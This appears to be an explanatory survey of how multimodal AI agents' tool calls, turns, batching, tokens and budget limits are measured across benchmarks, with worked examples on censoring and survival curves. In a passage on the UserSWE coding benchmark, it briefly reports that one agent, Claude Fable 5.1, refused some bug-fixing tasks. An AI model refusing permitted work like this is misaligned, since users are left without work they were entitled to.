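| Calls per task | Kimi-K3 | Kimi-K3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom | 7.67 | 2.96 |
| Direct reads of a supplied image | 0.43 | 3.29 |
| Python | 10.57 | 4.55 |
| Text recognition | 2.73 | 2.73 |
| All calls | 33.65 | 27.55 |

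K3 and K3.1-Pro looked at whole images about equally often but mostly used different tools to do it. A zoom call that doesn't specify a rectangle returns the whole image, just as a direct read does. Liu and colleagues added these whole-image zooms to the direct reads and found that K3 opened a complete image 3.63 times per task and K3.1-Pro 3.71 times. The difference in tool choice therefore doesn't show that K3 inspects details while K3.1-Pro views the whole image.

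Subtracting the direct reads from these totals leaves about 3.2 whole-image zooms per task for K3 and 0.4 for K3.1-Pro. K3 makes 4.7 more zoom calls per task than K3.1-Pro, and about 2.8 of those come from this change of interface. The remaining 1.9 are real crops or failed requests. Python calls also fell by more than half, so the models differ in more than the tool they use to open an image. Liu and colleagues note that K3.1-Pro scores higher on tests of visual perception. Better perception might explain why it uses fewer crops and less code, but not why it opens whole images with a different tool.

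A tool's name can be misleading, as in one run selected because the difference was large. K3 sent 19 zoom requests in a row without specifying a rectangle. Eleven failed because the image was too large, and eight returned the whole picture. K3 then cropped the image in Python. In the tool mix, the 19 zoom calls look like close inspection, although none of them enlarged a detail. The Python crop did, but it counts as code.

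A tool's share of calls can rise even when models don't use it more often. Both models used text recognition 2.73 times per task, but it made up 10 percent of K3.1-Pro's calls and 8 percent of the other model's, because K3.1-Pro made fewer calls in total.

### Which tools are on offer

A model can choose only from the tools that the harness provides. In *VisBrowse-Bench*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) ran the same models with no tools, with text search and page visits, and with a full set of five tools. The full set adds cropping, image search from words and image search from a picture. With only text search and page visits, every model has a visual share of zero because no visual tools are available.

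Limits on individual tools have a similar but weaker effect. *SkillRubric* (2026), a training method for multimodal agents, allows seven web searches and five image searches per run but sets no separate limit on zoom or code. Without the search limit, a model might make 14 web searches and six zooms. If it stops searching at the limit and changes nothing else, web searches fall from 70 to 54 percent of its tool calls.

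### Five models with the same nine tools

Zhou and colleagues found that object grounding, which detects objects from a phrase, makes up the largest share of every model's calls, from 45 percent for GPT-6 Sol to 63 percent for Qwen3-VL-32B. The table uses their counts for questions that each model also answered without tools, so its figures can differ by a percentage point from those for all calls. "Web" combines text search, image search and page visits, and "other" combines text recognition, depth estimation and camera movement.

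| Model | Object grounding | Zoom | Web | Code | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62% | 8% | 17% | 6% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64% | 9% | 11% | 7% | 9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 54% | 5% | 28% | 3% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 45% | 20% | 20% | 4% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53% | 18% | 15% | 2% | 12% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models differ mainly in their second most used tool. When the nine tools are counted separately, that tool is text search for Luna, at 17 percent of calls, and zoom for the other four models. Those four differ more clearly in how often they use zoom. Sol and Astra use it for about a fifth of their calls, which suggests that they may first locate an object and then inspect it, while the Qwen models use it for less than a tenth.

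They also report that the GPT models use a larger share of their calls for web retrieval. This is true of text search, which makes up 9 to 17 percent of the GPT models' calls and 3 to 6 percent of the Qwen models'. But when image search and page visits are included, Qwen3-VL-8B's share is slightly larger than Astra's.

These mixes fit the family pattern only in part. Over all nine tools, the Jensen–Shannon distance is about 0.1 both between the two Qwen models and between Sol and Astra. But Luna is about as far from Sol and Astra as it is from Qwen3-VL-8B, with a distance of about 0.2 in each case. All these distances are smaller than those in TAE-Bench, at least partly because pooling thousands of runs smooths out the differences on individual tasks.

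Object grounding is the most used tool largely because of the mix of questions in the benchmark. On counting and locating tasks, it accounts for 90 to 94 percent of calls by Luna and the two Qwen models, while Sol and Astra use zoom for about a quarter of theirs. Web tools dominate on search and research tasks. Calls are split between grounding and inspection on general questions about images, and fairly evenly among grounding, camera movement, depth and code on spatial reasoning. A benchmark with more research questions and fewer counting questions would change the mix of tools for all five models, even if their behaviour stayed the same.

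The overall mix also depends on how often a model uses tools at all. The smaller models often skip tools on spatial and general questions, so counting questions account for even more of their total tool calls. Liu and colleagues compare models on tasks that all of them solved, which keeps the set of questions the same but favours easier ones.

### What the order of calls adds

A run that crops an image, searches the web and crops again has the same mix of tool calls as one that crops twice and then searches. In the first run, the model may be checking what it found against the image, while in the second it makes no visual call after the search.

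*RACE* measures this with a pattern called visual-web-visual. A run has the pattern if one visual call comes before a web call and another comes after it, with any number of other calls in between. The calls can all come from a single turn, where they count in the order the model listed them. A run therefore has the pattern if the model sends a crop, a search and a second crop together, even though it chose the second crop before seeing the search results. Requiring the second visual call to come in a later turn than the search would exclude such cases.

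Yang and colleagues also record dependencies, where a value in one call comes from the result of an earlier one, because the order of calls alone doesn't show this. A visit to a web address is a dependency if an earlier search returned the address, but not if the address came from the user's question. They find possible dependencies by matching text, then use a language model to discard coincidences, such as a common date that appears in both the call and the earlier result.

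A model's overall mix of tools doesn't show whether it combined them within a run. A model that splits its calls equally between grounding and search might use both on every question, or never use both on the same one. Among runs with at least one call, Zhou and colleagues found two or more different tools in 32 percent for Qwen3-VL-32B, about 26 percent for Sol and Astra, and 12 to 21 percent for the other two models. Most of the differences in their table therefore concern which tool a model picks for a question. Only 4 to 16 percent of these runs combined tools from different groups, such as perception and code. In nearly all of those, the model first located or measured something in the image and then used code to calculate with the result.

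## Total turns and how calls are grouped into them

On the 93 TAE-Bench tasks where Kimi-K3.1-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max made nearly the same number of calls, Kimi-K3.1-Pro averaged 12.3 turns and Qwen3.8-Max averaged 19.2, so Qwen3.8-Max read results more often.

A call is a single use of a tool, such as reading a receipt or running a search. Each turn lets the model react to what earlier calls returned. Issuing several calls in one turn is called *batching*. A model that batches four searches writes all four before it sees any results. If it spreads them over four turns, it can use each result to plan the next search.

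### Calls per turn

Liu and colleagues measure this grouping with a ratio of totals:

calls per turn = calls in all runs / turns in all runs

The Lyon run has 6 calls in 5 turns, or 1.2 calls per turn. The ratio for all TAE-Bench runs combined is about 1.18. The turn totals include turns with no calls.

Dividing total calls by total turns gives long runs more weight than short ones. If a model makes 20 calls in 5 turns on one task and 45 calls in 45 turns on another, the ratio of totals is 65 / 50 = 1.3, while the average of the two runs' ratios, 4 and 1, is 2.5.

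A model that never batches calls averages slightly less than one call per turn, because submitting the answer takes a turn but doesn't count as a call. For example, 14 single calls and a submission take 15 turns, which gives 14 / 15 = 0.93 calls per turn. GPT-6 Astra averages 0.93 on both routine and strategic tasks, so it hardly ever batches calls.

The ratio can also misrepresent a typical turn. Kimi-K3.1-Pro averages 2.04 calls per turn on routine tasks, but its median turn with any calls has only one, and larger batches hold 73 percent of its calls.

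Calls in the same turn may not run at the same time. According to Anthropic's guide *Parallel tool use*, developers can run them together or one after another. Only timing records could show whether they overlapped.

Like Zhou and colleagues, Su and colleagues told their models to make at most one call per turn on AgentVista. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use*, Claude may also start calling tools one at a time if the developer returns each result in a separate message. A low ratio of calls to turns may therefore reflect how a program formats messages.

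Models can also group work inside a single call, as Astra did with its one Python program, and calls per turn would not measure this. In *DeployBench* (2026), which tests whether models can install and run research software, Grok-4.20 averaged 10.4 shell commands per task, which contained 115.3 smaller commands chained together.

### An audit of 32 receipts

One TAE-Bench task asks the model to audit 32 receipts. Liu and colleagues compared four models that all solved it.

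| Model | How it processed the receipts | Calls | Turns | Calls per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Combined them into four sheets | 14 | 12 | 1.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 32 text-recognition calls in two turns | 50 | 9 | 5.6 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 32 text-recognition calls in four turns | 73 | 17 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 32 text-recognition calls in eight turns | 85 | 58 | 1.5 |

Sol made the fewest calls. Terra made more than three times as many but took the fewest turns, because it asked for 16 receipts at a time. Sol had the fewest calls per turn, behind DeepSeek, which took nearly five times as many turns as Sol. Sol had combined the receipts into sheets before reading them, which left few calls to batch, so a low number of calls per turn doesn't show that a model organised its work badly.

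DeepSeek's slow progress had little to do with how it read the receipts. Outside text recognition, it made 53 calls in 50 turns. Liu and colleagues calculate that reading the receipts in two turns instead of eight would cut its total only from 58 turns to 52 if it otherwise behaved the same, which would still leave it 43 turns behind Terra.

These are single runs on one task, but the pattern also appears across 151 tasks that Terra, Sol and Astra all solved. Terra averaged the most calls, 18.1, in the fewest turns, 9.7. Astra averaged 14.7 calls in 15.8 turns, and Sol averaged 14.4 in 13.6.

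Two versions of a model can also differ more in turns than in calls. On the 49 image tasks that both Kimi models solved, K3.1-Pro made 18 percent fewer calls than K3 but took 47 percent fewer turns.

More batching isn't a general sign of a better model. Liu and colleagues compared 22 pairs of models, each pair from the same family. The more accurate model took fewer turns in 14 pairs but batched a larger share of its calls in only six.

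### Why tokens grow faster than turns

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and providers usually charge by the token. Liu and colleagues tested whether turns or calls better predict how many tokens a run uses. For each model, they fitted this formula:

log(1 + tokens) = a + b × log(1 + turns)

They fitted it on all tasks but one, predicted the tokens for the remaining task, and repeated this for every task. They then did the same with calls instead of turns. R² measures how much of the variation the predictions explain, where 1 is perfect. Across the 27 models, the median R² was 0.935 for turns and 0.790 for calls.

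The median slope b was 1.67 for turns, which means that doubling the turns roughly triples the tokens. The reason is that at each turn the model usually reads the whole conversation again. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) works through the simplest case, in which every turn adds t tokens. The model reads about t tokens at turn 1, 2t at turn 2 and kt at turn k. Over n turns, the total is:

t × (1 + 2 + … + n) = t × n(n + 1) / 2

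Ten turns use 55t tokens and twenty use 210t, nearly four times as many. The increase in TAE-Bench is smaller, probably in part because some of what the model rereads, such as the instructions and tool descriptions, stays the same length.

Batching reduces this rereading. Suppose each of 32 receipts adds 500 tokens of text, and count only the receipt tokens the model reads, including repeats, until it has seen them all. If it requests one receipt per turn, it reads 264,000 tokens in total. If it makes the same 32 calls in two batches of 16, it reads 8,000 tokens after the first batch and 16,000 after the second, or 24,000 in total.

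Astra and Terra show the effect on real tasks. On the 158 tasks that both solved, Astra made fewer calls per task than Terra (15.2 compared with 18.9) but used about 65,000 more tokens. Astra had about 69,000 more tokens of cache reads (earlier text that the provider had stored and reused), which accounts for the whole gap. It used fewer reasoning tokens than Terra, 693 compared with 1,049.

The link between turns and tokens is thus largely arithmetic. It helps predict token use, but it doesn't show that a model with more turns thought harder. Token use also doesn't translate directly into cost. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of ways to shorten an agent's context, prices cached input at a tenth of fresh input. At that rate, Astra's extra cache reads would cost about as much as 7,000 fresh input tokens.

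The share of input that comes from the cache also varies. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) measured cache hit rates of up to 99 percent for Claude Code, which mostly adds to the end of its history, and 1 percent or lower for a research agent that rearranges its context at each turn. Two runs with the same number of turns and tokens could therefore cost very different amounts.

### What working one call at a time may mean

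Models batch tool calls less on TAE-Bench's strategic tasks than on its routine ones. Among successful runs, the median model makes 1.31 calls per turn on routine tasks and 1.04 on strategic ones, and the number drops for 25 of the 27 models. The median share of calls issued in batches falls from 47 to 18 percent.

One plausible explanation is that the steps in a strategic task depend on each other. A model can read 32 receipts in any order, but it can't test a second explanation for a puzzling spreadsheet until it knows how the first one failed. Liu and colleagues say the drop is consistent with more cycles of observing and deciding.

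The figures don't prove this, because the two groups contain different tasks. Routine tasks may include more sets of similar files that suit batching. Some of the strategic figures also rest on very few runs. For example, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro solved only three strategic tasks.

A model may also work one call at a time out of habit. Astra does so on routine tasks as much as on strategic ones, so its single calls aren't a response to harder problems. Each turn gives a model a chance to react, but it could read a search result and still make the call it had already planned. Later calls that use values from earlier results, which Yang and colleagues check for, are better evidence of a reaction than the number of turns.

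In *W&D*, Lin, Liew and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test by changing how many calls a model made per turn. Before each generation, they added a message in which they told the model how many calls to make if it needed any. The experiment covered text-only web research, so the numbers may not apply to tasks with images.

On 100 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, GPT-5 scored 66 percent with one call per turn and 68 percent with three. Its average number of turns fell from 45.7 to 23.8, so it reached about the same accuracy with far fewer chances to react to results, though it probably made more calls in total. Lin and colleagues report that the 100 questions cost $102.50 with single calls and $65.70 with three per turn, and that the time per question fell from about 25 minutes to about 15. The agent in *RACE* also takes fewer turns with more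 calls in each.

Batching calls can lengthen a model's search as well as shorten it. When Lin and colleagues asked Qwen3-235B for three calls per turn, its average number of turns rose from 18.5 to 52.1, while its accuracy rose only from 8 to 11 percent.

Calls in the same turn can't use each other's results, but the model can compare those results to catch errors. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, a tool failed to read a document about tuition fees at Virginia Tech, and the language model summarising it invented an answer. The research model accepted that answer when it made one call at a time. When it made several at once, it got conflicting answers, noticed the problem and searched again.

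### Failed runs take more turns

Failed runs take more turns than successful ones for every TAE-Bench model, with a median ratio of 2.08. They also use a disproportionate share of tokens. For example, Kimi-K3 failed 31 percent of its tasks but used 77 percent of its tokens on them.

Harder tasks tend to take more turns and fail more often, so a long run isn't probably going wrong just because it is long. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 coding agents on the same 500 software problems. Each agent's failed runs were 14 to 112 percent longer than its successful ones. Among runs on the same problem, however, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps compared with 39.6 for failed ones. This comparison is also imperfect, because the successes and failures on a problem come from different agents, and stronger agents may work for longer. Still, it shows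 that we can't tell from the ratio of 2.08 whether stopping earlier would have helped.

The ratio also depends on how runs end. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which examines individual steps in agents' runs, found that failed runs were longer than successful ones on three of its four task sets. The exception was BFCL, a test of tool calling that ends a round as soon as the model does anything other than call a tool, so a confused model can't continue for long.

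Even within TAE-Bench, how runs end can change a comparison between models. On 52 tasks that both MiMo-V2.6 models failed, Pro averaged 62 turns and Flash averaged 44. On the eight of these tasks where both submitted a wrong answer, Pro averaged 87 turns and Flash averaged 97.

Agents with similar overall run lengths can also fail in different ways. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a set of 200 questions that agents answer with a chemistry simulator, all five agents had median runs of 7 or 8 steps. The GPT agents mostly failed by settling on an answer too early. Fewer than 10 percent of their failures reached the 24-step limit, compared with more than 60 percent of the failures by Claude Opus and Sonnet.

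### One model's turns as a measure of difficulty

Researchers sometimes use turn counts to describe tasks instead of models. Su and colleagues use the average number of tool-calling turns GPT-5 takes as a proxy for task complexity when they compare AgentVista with five other multimodal benchmarks. GPT-5 averages 12.67 turns on AgentVista and between 2.92 and 4.6 on the others.

This is reasonable evidence that GPT-5's runs are longer on AgentVista, but weaker evidence that the tasks need more steps, because GPT-5 fails about three quarters of them and its average may include a lot of unproductive searching. Su and colleagues also kept only tasks that required calls to at least two types of tool, which helps rule out very short runs.

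Other models give very different readings of the same 209 tasks.

| Model | Turns on AgentVista | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.74 | 17.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.99 | 17.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.67 | 27.3% |
| GPT-5 | 12.67 | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17.14 | 23.0% |

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have the same accuracy, but Sonnet takes nearly six times as many turns. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest accuracy of the models tested and takes about half as many turns as GPT-5.

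The argument becomes circular if we then use turns to compare the models. If we call AgentVista complex because GPT-5 takes 12.67 turns, and then call GPT-5 persistent because it takes 12.67 turns on complex tasks, we are using the same number as evidence about both the tasks and the model. Gemini 3 Pro would look efficient on "12.67-turn tasks", but that label only describes what GPT-5 did. If GPT-5 had checked its work less, the tasks would look simpler and Gemini less efficient, though neither the tasks nor Gemini would have changed.

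*Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), a benchmark of travel tasks, uses the average number of calls across models as a rough proxy for difficulty. Averaging makes the measure less dependent on one model's habits, but models may not agree on which tasks are hard. In *You Know What I Mean* (2026), models had to find the item on GitHub that a conversation referred to. The tasks that at least one model solved had no single order of difficulty, and the number of calls needed for the same task varied widely between models.

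A reference solution avoids the circularity because it doesn't depend on the models being compared. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) counts the calls and steps in annotated solutions to 145 tasks. Calls that can run in parallel share a step, so the average solution has 4.92 calls in 3.32 steps. But these numbers describe only one way to solve each task, and a model may find a shorter one. Liu and colleagues allow for this in TAE-Bench, where a model can use fewer calls than the reference solution and still get full credit.

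## What a limit on turns or calls does to the numbers

A model that needs more turns or tool calls than the limit allows usually gets the task wrong, so a tight limit lowers its accuracy. It also lowers the model's average number of calls, because no run can exceed the limit. If researchers halve the limit, the same model may look less accurate but more efficient.

### Ten runs with a ten-call budget

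Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, with a limit of ten tool calls on each. It answers six of them, after 3, 4, 4, 5, 7 and 8 calls. On the other four, it makes all ten calls and never answers.

The six answered runs contain 31 calls, an average of 5.2. All ten runs contain 71 calls, an average of 7.1. Both averages are lower than the model's average would be without a limit, because the first leaves out the four longest runs and the second counts them as complete at ten calls. If those four runs had ended after 12, 15, 20 and 30 calls, the average across all ten would have been 10.8.

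Statisticians call this problem *censoring*. If a run would take L calls without a limit and the budget is B, the log contains:

recorded calls = min(L, B)

For an exhausted run, we know only that L is at least B. Both averages are therefore too low, and the average over answered runs is the lower one. The error grows as the budget shrinks. If the budget were five calls per task and the model otherwise behaved the same, it would answer only four of the ten tasks, averaging 4.0 calls over the answered runs and 4.6 over all ten.

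A *survival curve* shows the share of runs that still have no answer after each number of calls, so there is no need to choose between the two averages.

| Calls made | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without an answer | 100% | 90% | 70% | 60% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 40% |

The median is 7 calls, where the curve reaches one half. It doesn't depend on how long the runs that exhausted their budget would have lasted, and any budget of seven calls or more would give the same median. With a budget of five, the curve would stop at 60 percent and the median would be unknown. The area under the curve up to ten calls is 7.1, which is also the average over all ten runs. Statisticians call this a restricted mean.

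Survival curves also let us compare models that had different limits. If one had ten calls and the other twenty, we can compare their curves over the first ten, provided neither adjusted its behaviour to its limit. The curves count right and wrong answers alike, though, so a model that guesses early will have a steep curve.

Runs that hit the limit without answering are the simplest case because they all stop at the same known point. Refusals and crashes need separate treatment. For example, the run that answered after five calls could have ended there in a refusal or a crash instead.

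| How that run ended | Estimated share of runs without an answer after 8 calls |
|---|---|
| The model answered | 40% |
| The model refused | 50% |
| The run crashed | 47% |

A model that has refused will not answer later, so its run stays unanswered, and five of the ten runs have no answer after 8 calls. A crashed run might have gone on to produce an answer, so the usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, includes it until the crash and then drops it. After 4 calls, 70 percent of the runs have no answer. The crash then leaves six runs in progress. One of these answers at 7 calls and another at 8, so the estimated share of runs without an answer after 8 calls is 0.7 × 5/6 × 4/5 = 0.47.

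This method assumes that the crashed run would have continued like the others. That is reasonable if a server failed at random, but not if the conversation outgrew the model's context window (the amount of text and images it can take in at once), because long runs are more likely to crash this way.

### Where a larger budget stops helping

*Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (Dragic, Rio and Ifrah, 2026) clearly shows the effect of censoring. Its agent answers questions about a fictional bicycle factory by searching a network of linked rules, concepts and data tables. The agent ran on DeepSeek V4-Flash with budgets of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 calls, on sets of 148 and 258 questions. The tasks are text-only, so the numbers may not carry over to images.

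With a limit of ten calls, the agent ran out on 118 of the 258 questions in the larger set, and its accuracy was 63.6 percent. With a limit of 30, it ran out on only 11. Accuracy rose steeply between these two limits and then levelled off. On the smaller set, the number of questions on which the agent ran out of calls fell from 62 to 3 over the same range, and accuracy levelled off at the same point.

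The average run on the larger set settled at about 13 turns, but accuracy kept rising until the budget reached about 30 calls. The average combines many short runs with a few long ones, so a limit set at the average would cut off the long ones.

The agent has to answer when its budget runs out, and Dragic and colleagues score that answer like any other. With the ten-call budget, the agent answered 140 questions before the budget ran out but got about 164 right in total, so at least 24 of its right answers must have come from exhausted runs. Marking every exhausted run as wrong would have given an accuracy of at most 54 percent from the same searches.

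Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar plateau on tasks with images in *EpiBench*. Each of the benchmark's 102 episodes is a chain of questions about figures and tables in research papers, which the agent has to find. They allowed 5, 10 or 15 tool calls per question and counted an episode as a success only if the agent answered every question correctly. Running out of calls on one question could therefore fail the whole episode, although an agent that reached the limit had one extra chance to answer from what it had already found.

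Success rose when the limit went from 5 to 10 calls and hardly changed from 10 to 15. Failures caused by reaching the limit fell sharply with the first increase and slightly with the second. Dong and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining failures come from how agents read, combine and remember evidence, and that more calls would not fix them.

However, the benchmark's design probably explains part of the plateau. When the last question of an episode requires earlier evidence, the agent has to answer it from memory, so it gets no tool calls on that question whether the limit on the others is 5 or 15. These last questions are also the hardest. GPT-5.2 answered 59 percent of them correctly, compared with 88 percent of the earlier ones. When Dong and colleagues allowed tools on the last question, success rose substantially, a benefit that the experiment with limits of 5, 10 and 15 calls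 could not detect.

The number of steps can keep growing after the scores stop improving. *AgriGym* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that give advice on plant health from photographs. A language model scored the advice from 0 to 4, and the process, including how well the agent's evidence supported the advice, from 0 to 6. The table shows one agent, apparently Qwen3-VL-4B, with three limits.

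| Step limit | Average steps | Answer score | Process score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.98 | 1.68 | 2.63 | 4.31 |
| 5 | 4.74 | 1.44 | 2.98 | 4.42 |
| 7 | 6.04 | 1.55 | 2.86 | 4.41 |

The average number of steps doubled, while the total score rose by only 0.1 out of 10. With a limit of three, an average of 2.98 means that at least 98 percent of the runs used all three steps. The average mostly reflects the limit, so it is nearly useless for describing the agent. The answer score was highest with the fewest steps, but it fell and then rose again as the limit increased, so the evidence that extra steps do harm is weak.

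The same problem affects comparisons between models. Luo and colleagues compared ten models with a limit of five steps. DeepSeek-VL2-Small averaged 5.00 steps and had a total score of 0.96, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged 2.45 steps and scored 7.03. Nearly every DeepSeek run used all five steps. Submitting the advice also counts as a step, so some of those runs may have finished naturally at step five. Others may have needed many more steps, in which case the averages understate the difference in length between the two models.

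### When the ranking depends on the limit

A limit may also affect some models more than others. In *UserSWE*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) had eleven coding agents fix bugs while a simulated user described the problem bit by bit. A turn in their study is one user message plus everything the agent does in response, so it can contain many turns in the sense used so far. The table shows how many of the 72 tasks each of four leading agents had solved after a given number of user messages.

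| Agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 23 | 34 | 45 | 48 | 54 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 | 41 | 48 | 55 | 57 | 58 |
| Grok-4.6 | 13 | 31 | 42 | 48 | 55 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 | 28 | 40 | 51 | 56 | 59 |

Fable leads the four agents after one message and is last after eight. Astra goes from last to first, with 9 tasks solved after one message and 59 after eight. Wu and colleagues count six different rankings of the agents across the eight possible message limits. A benchmark that allowed only one message per task would have reported only the first of these rankings.

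Some of these changes are very small. Astra's final lead over Opus and Grok is a single task, and several of the orders involve ties. Fable also refused some tasks, which count as unsolved. Of the 72 tasks, 50 end after five messages, so every later change comes from the 22 tasks with two linked bugs, which continue to eight. The early changes are more convincing. After one message, Fable had solved 14 more tasks than Astra, but Astra had overtaken it by the fourth.

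Wu and colleagues also give each agent a score that rewards solving a task early. If the budget is K turns and the agent succeeds at turn k, it scores:

(K + 1 − k) / K

A failed task scores zero. Opus has the highest average score, 0.640, while Astra solves the most tasks but comes fourth with 0.561. The score also depends on the message limit. An agent that succeeds at the third message scores 3/5 = 0.6 on a task with a limit of five and 6/8 = 0.75 on a task with a limit of eight.

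### Cutting old logs, rerunning, and telling the model

Wu and colleagues used one set of sessions for all eight budgets, counting how many tasks each agent had solved within each budget. Researchers can also rerun the model with an enforced limit, with or without telling it the limit. These three methods can give different results.

*RACE* applies limits to logs of finished runs, and counts a run as wrong if it had not answered within the limit. It compares Qwen3.5-27B before and after training on synthetic search tasks. These are the accuracies on BrowseComp-V³, a benchmark of visual web research.

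| Tool-call budget | 10 | 13 | 15 | 20 | 30 | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.7% | 22.7% | 25.7% | 31.3% | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| After training | 23.0% | 29.7% | 30.7% | 34.0% | 36.3% | 36.7% |

The trained model leads at every budget, by 2.7 to 7.0 points. "None" is slightly misleading, because the original runs were limited to 20 turns. Before training, the model made just under one call per turn, so it could rarely make more than 20 calls, which is probably why its accuracy hardly changes beyond 20. After training, it batched its calls, averaging 1.47 per turn, so it could make many more within the same 20 turns.

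At those rates, the trained model would make nearly 15 calls in ten turns and the original nine or ten, so a limit on turns would affect the two versions differently from a limit on calls. Anyone comparing a model that batches calls with one that doesn't has to decide whether to give them equal turns or equal calls.

Finished logs can also show how much long runs add to accuracy. On MM-BrowseComp, another search benchmark, the trained model averages 50.4 calls per run and answers 33.5 percent of the questions correctly. With a limit of 30 calls, it would still answer 29.9 percent correctly. Runs of more than 30 calls use a large share of the calls but supply only about a tenth of the right answers.

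Cutting old logs short at the limit requires no new runs. It gives the right result if the model would have made the same first calls with the limit in place. Apart from random variation, that should be true when the model doesn't know about the limit and the harness simply stops it. It may not be true if the harness warns the model or asks for a final answer. Dragic and colleagues tell their agent its budget at the start, warn it after it has used about 80 percent, and require an answer at the end. Their results show how well an agent copes with a limit it knows about, which old logs could not show.

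Some models perform very badly under a limit that isn't in their prompt. *Mini-o3* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to find small details in large, crowded images by zooming in repeatedly. *AdaTurn* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested that model with limits of 4 and 32 turns and compared it with a new model whose prompt states the limit. Both models started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table gives their accuracy on two benchmarks, a hard visual search test and a broader test with real-world images.

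| Model | VisualProbe-Hard, 4 turns | VisualProbe-Hard, 32 turns | MME-RealWorld, 4 turns | MME-RealWorld, 32 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-o3 | 26.5% | 48.0% | 50.1% | 65.5% |
| AdaTurn | 39.0% | 48.1% | 64.0% | 66.3% |

The two models are almost equal with 32 turns, but AdaTurn leads by more than 12 points on both benchmarks with four. When Liang and colleagues repeated the comparison with models built on Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap on VisualProbe-Hard was 21 points with four turns and 0.6 with 32.

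With 32 turns, Mini-o3 beats the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B by eight points on MME-RealWorld, but with four turns it scores below the original's 57.3 percent. The four-turn score alone would suggest that learning to zoom made the model worse. Liang and colleagues attribute the drop to "catastrophic truncation", in which the model keeps calling tools until the harness stops it, leaving no answer to score.

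AdaTurn differs from Mini-o3 in other ways besides being told its turn limit. It was trained with limits that varied from 4 to 12 turns. If it tries to call a tool on its last turn, the harness blocks the call and prompts it for its best answer. During training, that answer earns a reward if it is right, so the model also gets practice at answering from incomplete evidence.

Liang and colleagues tested several variants of this training, and all beat Mini-o3 with four turns. They conclude that practice at answering under pressure accounts for most of the gain. But the comparison doesn't show how Mini-o3 would have done if the harness had prompted it for a last answer too. Dragic and colleagues' ten-call runs suggest that such a prompt can recover a fair number of right answers without special training, at least on text.

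### Limits during training

A limit that applies only in training can still affect a model's behaviour in later tests. Mini-o3 and many similar models learn by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each question several times and a right answer earns a reward. Training then makes a run more or less likely according to its *advantage*, which compares its reward rᵢ with those of the other attempts at the same question:

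Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

A run that reaches a limit before answering gets zero reward. If any other attempt at the same question succeeded, the run's advantage is negative and training discourages it, even if one more zoom would have shown the model the right detail. With a limit of six turns, more than 20 percent of Mini-o3's runs reached a limit at the start of training. Lai and colleagues found that penalising these runs taught the model to answer early.

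Their solution is to multiply each advantage by 1 if the run finished and by 0 if it reached a limit, so that exhausted runs have no direct effect on training. Lai and colleagues trained the model with and without this change, using a limit of six turns both times, and then allowed many more turns in testing. The table shows how long the correct runs on VisualProbe-Hard were.

| Turns in correct runs | 1–3 | 4–7 | 8–15 | 16–31 |
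|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training penalises exhausted runs | 69.4% | 29.5% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Training ignores exhausted runs | 53.3% | 32.4% | 12.2% | 2.0% |

A separate comparison used two models trained from the same starting model with the same limit, but training penalized runs that hit the limit for only one of them. On the whole VisualProbe test set, correct runs averaged 3.0 turns with the penalty and 5.5 without it. Accuracy on the hard questions was 32.2 percent with the penalty and 44.4 percent without. Someone who saw only the test logs might call the first model hasty and the second thorough, without knowing that their training differed in this way.

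Mini-o3's accuracy kept rising as the test limit went from 4 to 32 turns, so it can make good use of far more turns than it had in training. AdaTurn also improved at 32 turns, although its training never allowed more than 12.

The size of the training limit may still matter. When Lai and colleagues compared limits of 6 and 12 turns, the model limited to 6 learned faster at first but stopped improving after about 150 training steps, and the model limited to 12 ended up more accurate. They also report that reducing the limit from 16 to 6 shortened training from ten days to about three with a negligible effect on test accuracy. These results are hard to reconcile, so it isn't clear how much a short training limit reduces accuracy.

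The context window can also limit turns. Mini-o3's window holds about 32,000 tokens, and every zoom adds an image to it. Lai and colleagues reduced the maximum image size to make room for more turns. With images of up to 2 million pixels, the model averaged 6.5 turns and scored 48.0 percent on the hard questions. With images of up to 12 million pixels, it averaged 1.0 turn and scored 36.1 percent, because the larger images left so little room that it learned to stop almost immediately. Someone looking only at the turn counts could conclude that the model tends not to zoom, when the image-size setting caused it to stop early.

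Training can also lengthen runs until they reach the limit. In *MTA-Agent*, Peng, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 32 billion parameters on questions that start from an image and require several linked searches. Training raised its average from 2.27 to 4.28 steps per run, with a limit of six. If some of the trained model's runs reached that limit, training increased its tendency to keep searching by more than these averages show.

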